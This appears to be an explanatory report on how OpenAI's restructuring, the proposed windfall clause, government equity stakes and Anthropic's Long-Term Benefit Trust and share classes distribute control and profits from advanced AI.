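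With these later claims, the chance of reaching $1 trillion must exceed about 13 per cent, instead of 3 per cent, for the cap to be the better bet. The $50 billion and its cap are both hypothetical, but the rising cap that The Economist reported would have a similar effect. Ten years of increases would raise the first investors' cap from $100 billion to $619 billion, with a break-even point of about $837 billion.

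Issuing new shares dilutes the foundation's stake. If new investors buy a fifth of the enlarged company, the foundation's 26 per cent becomes 20.8 per cent. But this is milder than the effect of new investment under the cap, when new investors' claims ranked ahead of the charity's rather than equally with them.

The warrant does not change any row of the table, because it pays nothing below a valuation of about $5 trillion. Above that, it returns some of the extreme gains that the cap used to reserve for the charity. The example also assumes that the company's value is divided up on a single day, whereas capped returns would have arrived over many years and shares already have a price.

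### Expropriation or a good bargain

Critics say the charity already owned the profits above the caps, and that the restructuring took most of them away. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz called the deal a potential theft. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reports his argument that a sale at fair market value would have left the nonprofit with more than 50 per cent of the shares. He argued that the nonprofit was selling the upside if AGI goes well, which could make the company worth trillions. OpenAI replied that the nonprofit received the warrant as well as its 26 per cent stake.

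OpenAI argues that the charity exchanged a distant possibility for a large asset it can use. Bret Taylor, the board's chair, wrote that the nonprofit now had "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives" (Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*). The old right might have produced nothing for decades, or ever. The company might also have raised less money with the cap in place, leaving less to share. Salamon's finding that foundations do better with an endowment than with a promised stream of income supports OpenAI's argument.

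Certainty gave the charity a good reason to accept some exchange, but that does not show that 26 per cent was enough. Investors wanted the cap removed, which suggests that they saw real value above it. The company insisted that the change was not a sale, so no auction or rival bid tested the price. Maryland's regulators had valued that kind of evidence most.

Not For Private Gain takes a position between the two. It would welcome the outcome if the stake and the warrant together were worth as much as the old right, based on the financial projections OpenAI had shown investors. Otherwise, it regards the exchange as a loss for the public. The answer depends on C, and OpenAI could settle much of the argument by publishing the caps as they stood in October 2025. The 26 per cent looks reasonable if later investors' claims ran to many hundreds of billions of dollars, but the critics are right about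 the money if those claims were small.

Official scrutiny probably got the charity a better price. Its stake was reportedly worth $30 billion in January 2025. OpenAI promised more than $100 billion in September, and the stake was worth $130 billion at closing. Part of that rise came from the company's higher valuation, but the charity's percentage rose too.

### Who decided

OpenAI had no members to vote on the terms. The foundation's board approved them unanimously, with independent financial advisers. The board has eight directors, including Altman, who according to press reports did not take shares in the new company. Seven of the eight also joined the company's board.

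Fortune (2025) reports that Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's research methods until 2030 or until someone verifies that AGI exists, whichever is sooner, and that OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. In return, Microsoft gave up its exclusive position as OpenAI's cloud supplier.

The two attorneys general represented the public. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity". Delaware Attorney General Kathy Jennings opened a review in October 2024 and hired her own lawyers and an investment bank, Moelis. She did not publish a valuation when she announced the result.

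California Attorney General Rob Bonta's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with the nonprofit records that he relied on information from OpenAI and its advisers, including for the view that the deal was financially fair to the charity. His agreement not to object also depended on the approval of the nonprofit's board. Both officials agreed not to oppose the deal, but neither approved it in the sense that a British society's members approved a conversion.

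Some of California's terms had little to do with humanity at large. OpenAI agreed to keep the headquarters of both organizations in the state, subject to its directors' duties, and must give notice before moving either. The agreement also mentions the thousands of jobs OpenAI has created there. Like the attorney general in the Hershey case, each of the two officials answers to the voters of a single state.

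### What the attorneys general obtained

The conditions mainly protect control and contain little about money. The table lists the main ones and their limits, most of which Not For Private Gain identified.

| Condition | Limit |
|---|---|
| The foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them | Shareholders with two thirds of the votes can also remove directors, up to a third of the board in any twelve months |
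| Directors may consider only the mission on safety and security | Other decisions, such as lobbying, are not covered |
| The foundation's safety committee can halt the release of a model | OpenAI has not published the 2024 document that sets out the committee's powers |
| The foundation must approve a sale of the company or a change in its mission | The foundation's board may choose to give up its Class N shares |
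| California gets 21 days' notice of a change of control or mission | Notice is not a veto, so the state might have to go to court |
| The company keeps the OpenAI Charter as its principles | The Charter is not in the company's certificate of incorporation, so it may not bind the company |

The Charter makes an unusual promise that OpenAI will stop competing with another project and help it if that project shares OpenAI's values, cares about safety, and comes close to building AGI first. An official in Jennings's office called the Charter one of the key concessions.

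The agreement also requires the company to give the foundation free access to its research, models and staff. If the two disagree about what the foundation needs, the foundation's board decides. The company must report publicly on its mission at least once a year. Its senior staff must be available to meet California officials every quarter, and members of the foundation's board must be available to meet them twice a year. The agreement ends only if both sides consent in writing.

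These terms are stronger than the December 2024 plan and weaker than the old structure, in which the nonprofit ran everything. The nonprofit also lost its right to govern AGI. OpenAI had once reserved AGI for the nonprofit and excluded it from Microsoft's licence, which left open the possibility of never selling it. Not For Private Gain describes this loss with regret but acknowledges that the old arrangement would have been hard to combine with a stock market listing. It also says that the attorneys general may supervise OpenAI more actively than before, now that they have specific promises to enforce and regular meetings.

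### How firm the foundation's control is

The largest weakness is that seven of the foundation's eight directors also sit on the company's board. The exception is Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs the safety committee and attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. A second director was required to leave the company's board within a year, which would still leave six on both. As company directors, they must consider shareholders on most questions, but as foundation directors they owe their loyalty to the public. The attorneys general required them to take annual training on the difference.

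Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). He overlooks the board's attempt to overrule the company's leaders in November 2023, but that attempt failed within days, which supports his conclusion. Class N stock gives the foundation a legal power much like the one the board had then, and it does nothing about the threat of staff leaving.

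When the nonprofit and the company have overlapping boards, the nonprofit's control may protect managers as well as the mission. Not For Private Gain cites a Financial Times report from February 2025 that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit to fend off a hostile takeover by Elon Musk. If the foundation's directors are loyal mainly to the company, these rights would protect them from the company's other shareholders and do little for the public.

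The other shareholders' power is limited for now. If every share carries one vote, the foundation's 26 per cent stake means that holders of about 90 per cent of the other shares would have to vote together to remove a director the foundation wanted to keep. Microsoft could prevent that by abstaining. The foundation's position weakens as its stake falls.

The warrant worsens the foundation's conflict between protecting the company's value and halting a risky model, because it rewards a very high share price by a fixed date. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this gives the foundation a reason to favour speed. The old right to profits above the cap had the same problem, perhaps to a greater degree, because it paid nothing unless the company became enormous.

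### Musk's lawsuit

Musk helped found OpenAI and left the nonprofit's board in February 2018. He later sued, arguing that OpenAI had abandoned its charitable purpose. He lost in May 2026 because he brought his claims too late, so the verdict did not settle whether a charity may give up a right like this one, or whether the price was fair. An appeal would have to overturn the finding on timing before a court could reach those questions.

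The ruling on Musk's delay does not determine what a state can do, and Bonta reserved all his rights when he signed the California agreement. CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) describes that agreement as settling the state's investigation, but in 2026 Bonta's office told the EyesOnOpenAI coalition, to which Bracy belongs, that it was investigating the company. The investigation's scope is not public.

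### The foundation's money

The OpenAI Foundation reported net assets of about $14 million and grants of $7.6 million in its tax filing for 2024, the last full year before the restructuring. A year later its interests in the company were worth $167 billion, made up of $140.2 billion in shares and $26.8 billion in rights to further shares, according to EconoTimes. The filing evidently gave little or no value to the right to profits above the cap, so the difference between $14 million and $167 billion doesn't show how much richer the charity became.

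Almost all of the $41 million that the foundation gave away in 2025 went to 208 American nonprofits, in areas such as AI literacy, technology training for young people and mental health support for veterans (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Foundation to Donate $40.5 Million to US Nonprofits* (2025)). The $41 million was about 0.02 per cent of the foundation's $167 billion in assets. At the rates Maryland's consultants assumed for an endowment, assets of that size could support between $6.7 billion and $7.8 billion a year.

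The comparison is a little unfair for 2025, because the foundation had owned its shares for only two months by the end of the year, and it can't spend shares in a private company without selling them. In March 2026 the foundation pledged $1 billion in grants over the next year, partly to soften the effect of AI on jobs (Beaty 2026, *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion*). It has also committed $25 billion to health research and to protecting society against AI's risks, but did not say in the announcement when it would spend the money.

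### The stock market listing

A stock market listing would make the foundation's shares much easier to sell. OpenAI filed confidentially for one in June 2026, when it was valued at $852 billion, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*. Bracy's coalition of more than 50 organizations asked the US Securities and Exchange Commission to pause the listing or attach conditions until OpenAI had disclosed the risks of its structure. Investors would be buying into a company whose controlling shareholder must put a charitable mission ahead of the share price.

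In September Altman ruled out a listing in 2026, saying the company had a lot to do on safety and alignment, and on how the industry and governments could work together (Ma (2026), in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027* (Garfinkle, 2026) reports that he did not blame the markets. Annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier, according to EconoTimes.

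When OpenAI lists its shares, the foundation will have to choose between selling shares to raise money and keeping its influence over the board. If it sold half its stake, removing a director against its wishes would take the votes of about 77 per cent of the other shares, down from 90 per cent today. If it sold everything, two thirds would be enough, though the foundation would still appoint the replacement.

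## The windfall clause and promises to give wealth away

OpenAI's profit cap depended on how much each investor had put in, whereas a windfall clause depends on how large a firm's profits are compared with the world economy. Under a windfall clause, early investors could therefore earn any multiple of their money before the firm owed anything. O'Keefe and colleagues published the full version of their proposal in January 2020. An AI firm would sign a contract with a distributor, an organization that would receive the money and spend it for the public good.

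### The schedule

The firm's payments would depend on its annual pre-tax profit as a share of gross world product, the total output of all countries. The rates rise in steps, as with income tax, and each applies only to the profit inside its bracket. O'Keefe and colleagues offer this schedule as an illustration.

| Profit as a share of world output | Rate on profit in this bracket |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
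| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

*The Windfall Clause* gives the example of a firm that earns $5 trillion in 2060, when the OECD expects world output to be $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars). The firm owes nothing on its first $268 billion. It owes 1 per cent of the next $2,412 billion, which is $24 billion, and 20 per cent of the remaining $2,320 billion, which is $464 billion. The total is $488 billion, a little under 10 per cent of its profit. Shared equally among ten billion people, that would be about $49 each.

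When O'Keefe and colleagues wrote, only the oil company Saudi Aramco earned enough to owe the 1 per cent rate, and they found no firm in history that would have reached the 20 per cent rate. World output is now somewhat over $100 trillion a year, so payments would begin at a profit of just over $100 billion, about twice OpenAI's current annualized revenue.

The 1 per cent bracket raises little money, but it gives the firm and the distributor some practice. It also creates evidence that the firm meant the contract to be binding, which would be hard to deny in court after years of small payments.

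### A cheap promise that becomes expensive

O'Keefe and colleagues argue that firms might sign because a promise about an unlikely fortune costs very little. Let p be the chance that the firm ever earns windfall profits, D the yearly payment if it does, and T the number of years until the first payment. They reduce the value of a payment by 10 per cent for each year of waiting and assume that the payments then continue for ever. The expected cost today is:

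C = p × D × 0.9^T / 0.1

For a firm in 2019 with a 1 per cent chance of owing $488 billion a year from 2060, the expected cost of the promise has a present value of $649 million. The more usual method of discounting, dividing by 1.1 for each year, gives about $1.1 billion. The largest corporate donor of 2015, the drug company Gilead Sciences, gave away $414 million that year, so a large technology company could afford the promise.

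In return for its pledge, the firm might get goodwill from customers, an advantage in hiring, and a government less inclined to tax or seize its profits. These benefits would begin the day it signed.

The table uses the same formula to show how the cost grows as the odds and the waiting time change, with the payment fixed at $488 billion a year.

| Chance of windfall profits | Years until the first payment | Expected cost today |
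|---|---|---|
| 1% | 41 | $649 million |
| 10% | 20 | $59 billion |
| 50% | 5 | $1.4 trillion |

By the last row the promise costs more than 2,000 times as much as it did at the start. A firm that had not yet signed would be very unlikely to sign then, and O'Keefe and colleagues accept that "the clock is ticking". A firm that had signed would have a strong reason to look for a way out, and its directors and investors might have changed since it made the promise. OpenAI's profit cap lasted only six years.

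Some ways of avoiding payment are fairly easy to block. If a firm moves its profits into a subsidiary, the contract can count the profits of the whole group. A firm might also sell its AI business to one that had not signed, but the sale price would count as profit, so its shareholders would gain only if the buyer paid more than the business was worth to them. It is harder to deal with a firm that reports less profit because it spends more on data centres or staff. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest basing the payments on the firm's stock market value instead, since managers can't push that down without upsetting shareholders. But a firm might then owe money in a year when it made a loss.

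Investors may also prefer a rival that has not signed a windfall clause. OpenAI made the same complaint about its cap. To address this, the firm could pay the distributor in shares and let new investors buy shares that rank ahead of the distributor's. This would make it easier to raise money, but it would put the public behind each new group of investors, as OpenAI's charity was under the cap.

### Directors, shareholders and the courts

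A company's directors must act in its interests, so shareholders might object to a promise to give away hundreds of billions of dollars. O'Keefe and colleagues think that Delaware law, under which many large American companies are incorporated, allows directors to make such a promise. Delaware courts rarely second-guess business decisions, and they allow gifts to charity because goodwill benefits a company. Gifts have to be reasonable, and the courts use the federal tax rules as a guide, which let a company deduct gifts of up to 10 per cent of its taxable income.

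Under the illustrative schedule, payments pass 10 per cent of profit once the firm earns about 1.9 per cent of world output, and reach 18 per cent when it earns a tenth of world output. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a court should judge the promise by its expected cost on the day of signing, and compare it with share options. Investors valued Facebook at $100 million in 2005. Later that year, the company gave Mark Zuckerberg options that eventually earned him $5.3 billion before tax. The award was probably appropriate at the time, though it looks absurd in hindsight.

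This reasoning protects only firms that sign early. If windfall profits were imminent, the expected cost would be enormous, and shareholders would have a much stronger case against the directors. The legal opportunity to sign therefore closes at about the same time as the economic one. The argument should be easier to make at a public benefit corporation, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, whose directors must already consider a public purpose.

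Shareholders would have about three years from signing to sue. In a 1990s case about a ten-year shipping contract, a Delaware court held that carrying out a contract does not restart that period, so shareholders could not wait to sue until the payments became large. Courts are also reluctant to cancel a contract when doing so would harm an innocent party. O'Keefe and colleagues admit that judges might depart from precedent for a contract this unusual.

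If the firm refused to pay, the distributor could sue. The clause would be an ordinary contract if the distributor promised something in return, such as publicizing the firm's gifts. American courts often enforce even a one-sided promise to a charity, although courts in California and New York do so only if someone has already acted in reliance on it.

The distributor would have the same role as the Nationwide Foundation, which holds a claim to members' windfalls. Someone would have to create it long before there was any money and keep it independent for decades. The 2020 report sketches several designs, including a Windfall Trust with everyone alive as an equal beneficiary. Beneficiaries could hold the trustees to account, but suing the firm would be up to the trustees. Another suggestion is to let an outside party sue a distributor's managers for misusing the money, because attorneys general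 have little incentive to do so.

English law may offer less protection. *England & Wales & Windfalls*, a legal analysis posted on an online forum, concludes that there is effectively no remedy if a firm breaks the promise, because damages calculated in the usual way are unlikely to be adequate.

### What the clause might do to a race

A windfall clause might also affect how carefully firms build powerful AI. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds the clause to a model of an AI race that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman published in 2016.

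In the model, each firm has a capability, which is how fast it could go if it took no care, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a firm down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the firm with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the chance of avoiding a disaster that would leave every firm with nothing.

A safe win is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each loser. Here e is the enmity between firms, or how bad a rival's victory is compared with a disaster. If e is 0.5, losing to a rival is half as bad as a disaster.

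Suppose everyone knows that the leader is ahead of the runner-up by g. The leader will then choose a safety level of g/e, where e is the level of enmity, or 1 if g is at least e. If the leader were any more careful, the runner-up could gain by cutting its own safety and overtaking. With a gap of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4, so there is a 60 per cent chance of disaster.

Now suppose that every firm has pledged a share t of the prize to good causes. Let d measure how bad firms think it is for the money to go to those causes, again compared with a disaster. Winning and losing become more alike, and enmity falls to:

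e × (1 − t)/(1 − t × d)

The table continues the example, with d set at 0.4.

| Share of prize pledged | Chance of avoiding disaster | Value of the race to the leader | Value to the runner-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 10% | 43% | 0.41 | 0.22 |
| 50% | 64% | 0.51 | 0.35 |
| 71% | 100% | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| 100% | 100% | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Both firms gain from the clause, because part of a safe prize is worth more to them than all of a prize that a disaster will probably destroy. The leader does best with the smallest pledge that guarantees full safety, which is 71 per cent in this case.

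The 10 per cent row is roughly what the 2020 schedule would take from a firm earning 2 per cent of world output, and the risk in that row barely changes. A schedule gentle enough for firms to accept may therefore do little for safety, at least in this model.

Bova and colleagues find that firms have more reason to join a windfall clause when the race is more dangerous, for example when there are more competitors or their capabilities are closer. They also find that once firms know who is ahead, they usually still prefer the clause to having none, although the leader would like to weaken it. They conclude that an early promise is credible. They are more optimistic than O'Keefe and colleagues, who expect firms to become less willing to sign once windfall profits are in sight. O'Keefe and colleagues weigh the cost to a firm against goodwill and lower political risk, while Bova and colleagues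 weigh it against the disaster that the clause might prevent.

The result depends on every competitor signing, because in the model a single refusal stops the clause from taking effect. The clause also fails if firms dislike the chosen causes almost as much as a disaster. A leader far enough ahead to be fully safe without the clause would only lose money by joining, yet this is the firm most likely to earn windfall profits.

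Bova and colleagues also assume that nobody can earn windfall profits without risking a disaster, that all the firms understand the danger, and that the winner pays what it owes. The last assumption is doubtful, since a firm with that much money might be able to defeat or corrupt whoever tried to enforce the contract.

### No signatories

No AI developer appears to have signed a windfall clause. OpenAI helped to fund the 2020 report by O'Keefe and colleagues. The Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford research centre that published it, planned further discussions with OpenAI and the Partnership on AI, an industry-backed nonprofit. *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) still described the clause as one that firms could choose to adopt. O'Keefe and colleagues were not very confident that firms should adopt it, and mainly wanted to start a discussion.

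Developers and politicians have since made other promises and proposals, most of which are further from being enforceable than a signed clause would be.

| Promise or proposal | Size | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic founders' pledge | 80% of their wealth | Public statement |
| Anthropic staff pledges | Shares, with donations matched by the company | Pledges; legal form unclear |
| OpenAI's Public Wealth Fund | No fixed amount | Policy proposal |
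| OpenAI stake for the US government | 5%, about $42.6 billion | Early talks in July 2026, no agreement |
| American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act | 50% of the largest AI firms' stock | Bill in Congress |

None of the five is known to be a completed transfer, unlike the OpenAI Foundation's stake, which came out of a restructuring that two attorneys general had reviewed.

### Personal pledges at Anthropic

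In January 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the thing to worry about was "a level of wealth concentration that will break society". Fortune (2026) reported at the time that all seven of the company's founders had pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth. In June Amodei's sister Daniela, another founder, described philanthropy as built into the way they think the company should be run, according to a second Fortune article (2026). Staff have also pledged shares, and the company matches donations, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Co-Founders Pledge to Donate 80% of Wealth as AI Risks Mount*.

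The founders' pledge seems to be a statement of intent. No charity appears to have a claim it could take to court, and the founders have not published how much they have given so far in total. The Giving Pledge, in which billionaires promise to donate more than half of their wealth, is also not binding. By contrast, entrepreneurs who join a scheme called the Founders Pledge legally commit to giving away part of what they receive when they sell their shares.

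Employees can make their promise firmer by transferring shares to a charity now, since a transfer is hard to undo. It is unclear how many of Anthropic's staff have done this.

O'Keefe and colleagues cite studies in which people gave more when they had promised the money before receiving it, so even an informal pledge may have some effect. But a personal pledge covers only the wealth of the people who make it. If the founders together owned 10 per cent of a company, an 80 per cent pledge would cover 8 per cent of the company's value. The other shareholders would owe nothing, however large the profits became. Only the founders choose the causes.

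### A stake for the government

OpenAI proposed its Public Wealth Fund in April 2026 to "ensure that people directly share in the upside" of AI growth, according to the American Action Forum, a think tank. By then Altman had been privately pitching a government stake to officials, Fortune (2026) reported in June. President Trump had ordered work on a national wealth fund in February 2025.

On 2 June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill that would make the largest AI firms hand over half of their stock in a one-time tax. According to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms*, a seven-member commission would oversee a fund that would pay money to the public as it grew. The government would also get votes and seats on the companies' boards. Three days later Trump said that the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic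 and xAI, though Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) described Anthropic as not taking part.

By July OpenAI was in early talks about giving the government 5 per cent of its shares, according to The American Bazaar's *OpenAI discusses 5% government stake ahead of planned IPO* (2026). Under the plan, other AI companies would contribute similar stakes to a fund like Alaska's, which invests the state's oil revenue and pays residents a yearly dividend. It was unclear whether Anthropic, Google or Meta would agree, and the plan would probably need approval from Congress.

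At OpenAI's valuation of $852 billion, the stake would be worth about $125 for each American. If the fund paid out 4 per cent a year, the dividend would be $5. Half of OpenAI would be worth about $1,250 each and would pay $50 a year at the same rate. These sums would be much larger if the company grew as its investors hope.

If OpenAI issued new shares to the government, all its existing shareholders would bear the cost, including the OpenAI Foundation. The foundation, which has a 26 per cent stake, would lose about $11 billion meant to benefit all of humanity, and that money would go to the residents of one country. O'Keefe and colleagues saw this as a general weakness of taxing AI profits, since the countries where the firms are based would keep most of the proceeds.

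Ownership would also give the government an interest in the firms' growth, as Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) points out. In June 2026 OpenAI delayed the wider release of GPT-5.6 after the White House asked it to, citing national security. A government that owned 5 per cent of the company would lose money if such a request lowered the share price.

The government's record with its existing shares is not reassuring. According to Fortune (July 2026), its stake in the chipmaker Intel has risen from $8.9 billion to $42 billion, but no budget document records the gain. When the government bought shares on a large scale in the 2008 financial crisis, Congress provided for supervision by law.

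Under a windfall clause, the public depends on the firm to keep its word when the profits arrive, but once shares have been transferred to a public fund, it no longer does. O'Keefe and colleagues recognized this advantage in a similar proposal, but thought firms would resist it because the cost comes immediately. They also warned that the US government might have to compensate a company whose shares it took by force. Sanders's bill calls the transfer a tax, which may weaken that objection, though companies would probably challenge it in court.

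The public would then depend on Congress, which could change the fund's rules. Voters might prefer larger dividends now to a larger fund later. As with the building societies, the people who would lose most would be too young to vote or not yet born.

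## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust chooses most of the company's directors but gives the public no right to the profits, which is the reverse of a windfall clause.

### A trust without beneficiaries

Most trusts hold property for particular people, such as the pupils of a school. Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), who all advised Anthropic on the design of its trust, explain in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that it is a purpose trust, which trustees run to achieve an aim. The trustees must use their powers to make sure that Anthropic combines making a profit with its mission of developing AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity".

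The trust relies on a Delaware statute for trusts whose purposes are not charitable, so the state's attorney general does not ordinarily supervise it, although she does supervise the OpenAI Foundation. The company and groups of stockholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough can enforce the trust's rules in court, but members of the public cannot.

The trust has five seats. The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, serve one-year terms and elect their successors. The company's board chose the first five after a year-long search. The trustees must consult the directors and the chief executive before they appoint anyone. They can ask the company for any information they reasonably need, although it can withhold some, such as customers' confidential data.

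Of the first five trustees, only the chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health charity, was still serving in October 2026. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists the other trustees at that time as Richard Fontaine, head of a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. The fifth seat was empty.

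The trust's power comes from its Class T control shares. These first let it elect one of five directors, then two, then three, as time passed or the company raised more money. Anthropic said in 2023 that a young company works best with simple governance and needs stronger checks as its effects on society grow. The trust now fills four of the board's seven seats.

The trust's directors did not have a majority on Anthropic's board in early October 2026, because one of the trust's four seats had been vacant since a director resigned in May. That left three directors elected by the trust and three by stockholders. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, had the casting vote in a tie, according to loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

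According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), the prospectus rules out any role for the trustees in daily management or strategy. Anthropic must tell them in advance about certain major steps, such as handing a sufficiently capable model to someone else. If they object, they must persuade or replace the directors they elected.

### Five classes of share

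The prospectus that Anthropic filed on 26 October 2026 describes "a novel capital and corporate governance structure" with five classes of common stock.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Right to profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| T | The trust (one share) | Elects and removes most of the directors | No |
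| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% of votes on general matters, including the other directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | "Only on certain limited matters" | No |

Class N is almost the opposite of the OpenAI Foundation's share class of the same name, which carries control and no money.

Lichtenberg reports that each founder also owns about 240 million Class A shares. Judging by the share price and valuation, the company had about 18 billion shares when it went public, so the seven founders together own about 9 per cent of it. If they all give away 80 per cent of their shares, as they have pledged, they will own about 2 per cent but still have 50.1 per cent of the general votes. New share issues cannot reduce their percentage of the votes.

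Anthropic has also put 846.8 million Class N shares, about 5 per cent of the company, into what Lichtenberg calls its own Public Benefit Fund. The shares were worth about $70 billion at the launch price. The fund is separate from the trust's powers, and its shares carry economic rights but no votes. If Anthropic controls the fund, the public's claim on that money is weaker than its claim on the OpenAI Foundation's assets, which belong to a separate charity overseen by two attorneys general.

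### How the founders' share works

Stockholders elect the three directors whom the trust does not choose. Even if every Class A shareholder voted for a rival candidate, the founders could keep a sitting director by 50.1 to 49.9 percent. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any vote.

They can do so only if the founders are divided, because four founders who agree can direct all the Class F votes. When a majority of the founders cannot agree, the Class F votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. If 70 per cent of the Class A votes then went to the rival, the rival would win with 70 per cent overall.

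The Class F share disappears once the founders' company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. If three stay, two of them who agree could presumably direct the block. The Class T share has no expiry date.

The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that the company asked its shareholders to approve the founders' special shares. Besides their votes, those shareholders gave up the board seat that Anthropic had created in 2023 for investors to elect, so that they would be represented "into the future". Three years later, the trust and the founders between them elect every director.

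Shareholders can sometimes give away shares and keep the votes. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, found two agreements filed with the prospectus that give Amodei the votes of shares held by two charities. The charities cannot revoke the agreements.

Once the Class F share is gone, the directors will serve three-year terms in three groups, one of which will be elected each year. Companies once favoured this arrangement as a defence against hostile takeovers, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report. An outsider who won every available seat in one year would have to wait for the next election to win more.

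### Who can undo the trust

Morley and colleagues describe three ways of making a major change to the trust under the 2023 terms:

- The trustees and the stockholders could agree on it.
- The trustees and the directors could agree on it, but only until the trust had the power to elect most of the board.
- A large enough majority of stockholders could make the change without the trustees. The majority required would grow over time.

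The third route attracted criticism early. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the blog AI Lab Watch, argued that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. Outsiders could not check because the company had not published the details.

The company's charter did not contain the answer either. Under the version in force in early October, the Class T share could become ordinary stock only with the trust's consent. The LessWrong post inferred that any power to override the trustees had to be in the trust agreement, which was still private. Anthropic filed that agreement with the prospectus later that month.

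Before the filing, the reported threshold for abolishing the trust was 85 per cent. The front page of the prospectus, which summarizes the powers of each class, gives no figure. If 85 per cent is right and the founders' 50.1 per cent counts towards it, the founders would need the holders of about 70 per cent of the other votes to join them. Nobody could reach the threshold without the founders, so an activist investor could not buy enough shares to abolish the trust.

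This looks stricter than the rules for a building society, where a conversion can pass with the votes of 37.5 per cent of savers and a majority of the borrowers who vote. But a high percentage protects an arrangement less when a few people hold most of the votes. In a society with a million savers, 37.5 per cent means at least 375,000 people, while at Anthropic four people can direct more than half of the general votes.

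If Mowshowitz is right that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, the founders would not need outside investors' support to do so. The employees' votes could come from Class E shares, Class A shares or both.

The people who could overrule the trustees are also the most likely to disagree with them. If the trust's four directors dismissed the chief executive because they thought he was releasing models too quickly, Anthropic's staff could threaten to leave, as OpenAI's did in 2023. The staff might also be able to vote with the founders to change the trust.

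They would have a financial interest in the result. If investors thought that removing the trust would add 5 per cent to the company's value, a founder with 240 million shares would gain about $1 billion at the launch price, or $200 million after giving away 80 per cent. This is a much weaker temptation than the one building society members faced, since nobody receives a payment for abolishing the trust, and the share price might not rise. Many employees presumably joined because they believed in the company's mission. But a founder or employee who wanted to release a model sooner would have a financial reason as well as any others.

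### What public benefit status adds

Ordinary company law leaves some doubt about how far directors may put other people's interests ahead of stockholders'. Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation, which removes much of that doubt. Its directors must weigh stockholders' interests, the company's public purpose, and the interests of people the company materially affects.

The law does not tell directors how much weight to give each interest they must balance. They meet the duty if their decision is informed, free of conflicts of interest and not so unreasonable that no sensible person would approve it. The company must also report to its stockholders on its public purpose at least every two years.

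Only stockholders who own enough shares can sue over the balance. At a private company, the plaintiffs must together own 2 per cent of the shares, which would have been worth $30 billion at Anthropic's launch valuation. At a listed company, they need only $2 million worth, or about 24,000 shares at the launch price. The listing therefore made it far easier to sue the directors, but this may not help the public much, because stockholders are more likely to complain that the company is spending too much on its mission than too little.

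A company can also give up its status as a public benefit corporation. Delaware used to require a two-thirds vote of the shares for this, but since 2020 it has required only the ordinary majority for changing a charter, unless the charter sets a higher one. The directors must propose the change first, so at Anthropic the trust's directors could refuse to put it to a vote. If they agreed, the founders' 50.1 per cent would be enough under the ordinary rule, even if all the other stockholders objected.

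A company can give up benefit corporation status with little public notice, as Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, did. It registered in 2023 as a benefit corporation, Nevada's version of the public benefit corporation. It had dropped the status by May 2024, but this did not become widely known until August 2025. Altman's letter to OpenAI's employees in May 2025 still called xAI a public benefit corporation. xAI had no trust or foundation that could have objected.

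The trust also gives Anthropic's public purpose some protection if the Class T share ever passes to another holder. According to KSL, directors would still have to follow the company's public benefit provisions even if the new holder had no such duty. Anthropic described its plans for such cases as a way to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change".

### The case for the design

Investors have put large sums into Anthropic, and some also sell it computing power. Without special share classes, investors might eventually choose the whole board. Currently, Amazon and Google cannot vote their Class N shares, and public shareholders cannot demand faster releases by threatening to replace the directors. According to Popular AI, this could protect long-term research from pressure for quick returns.

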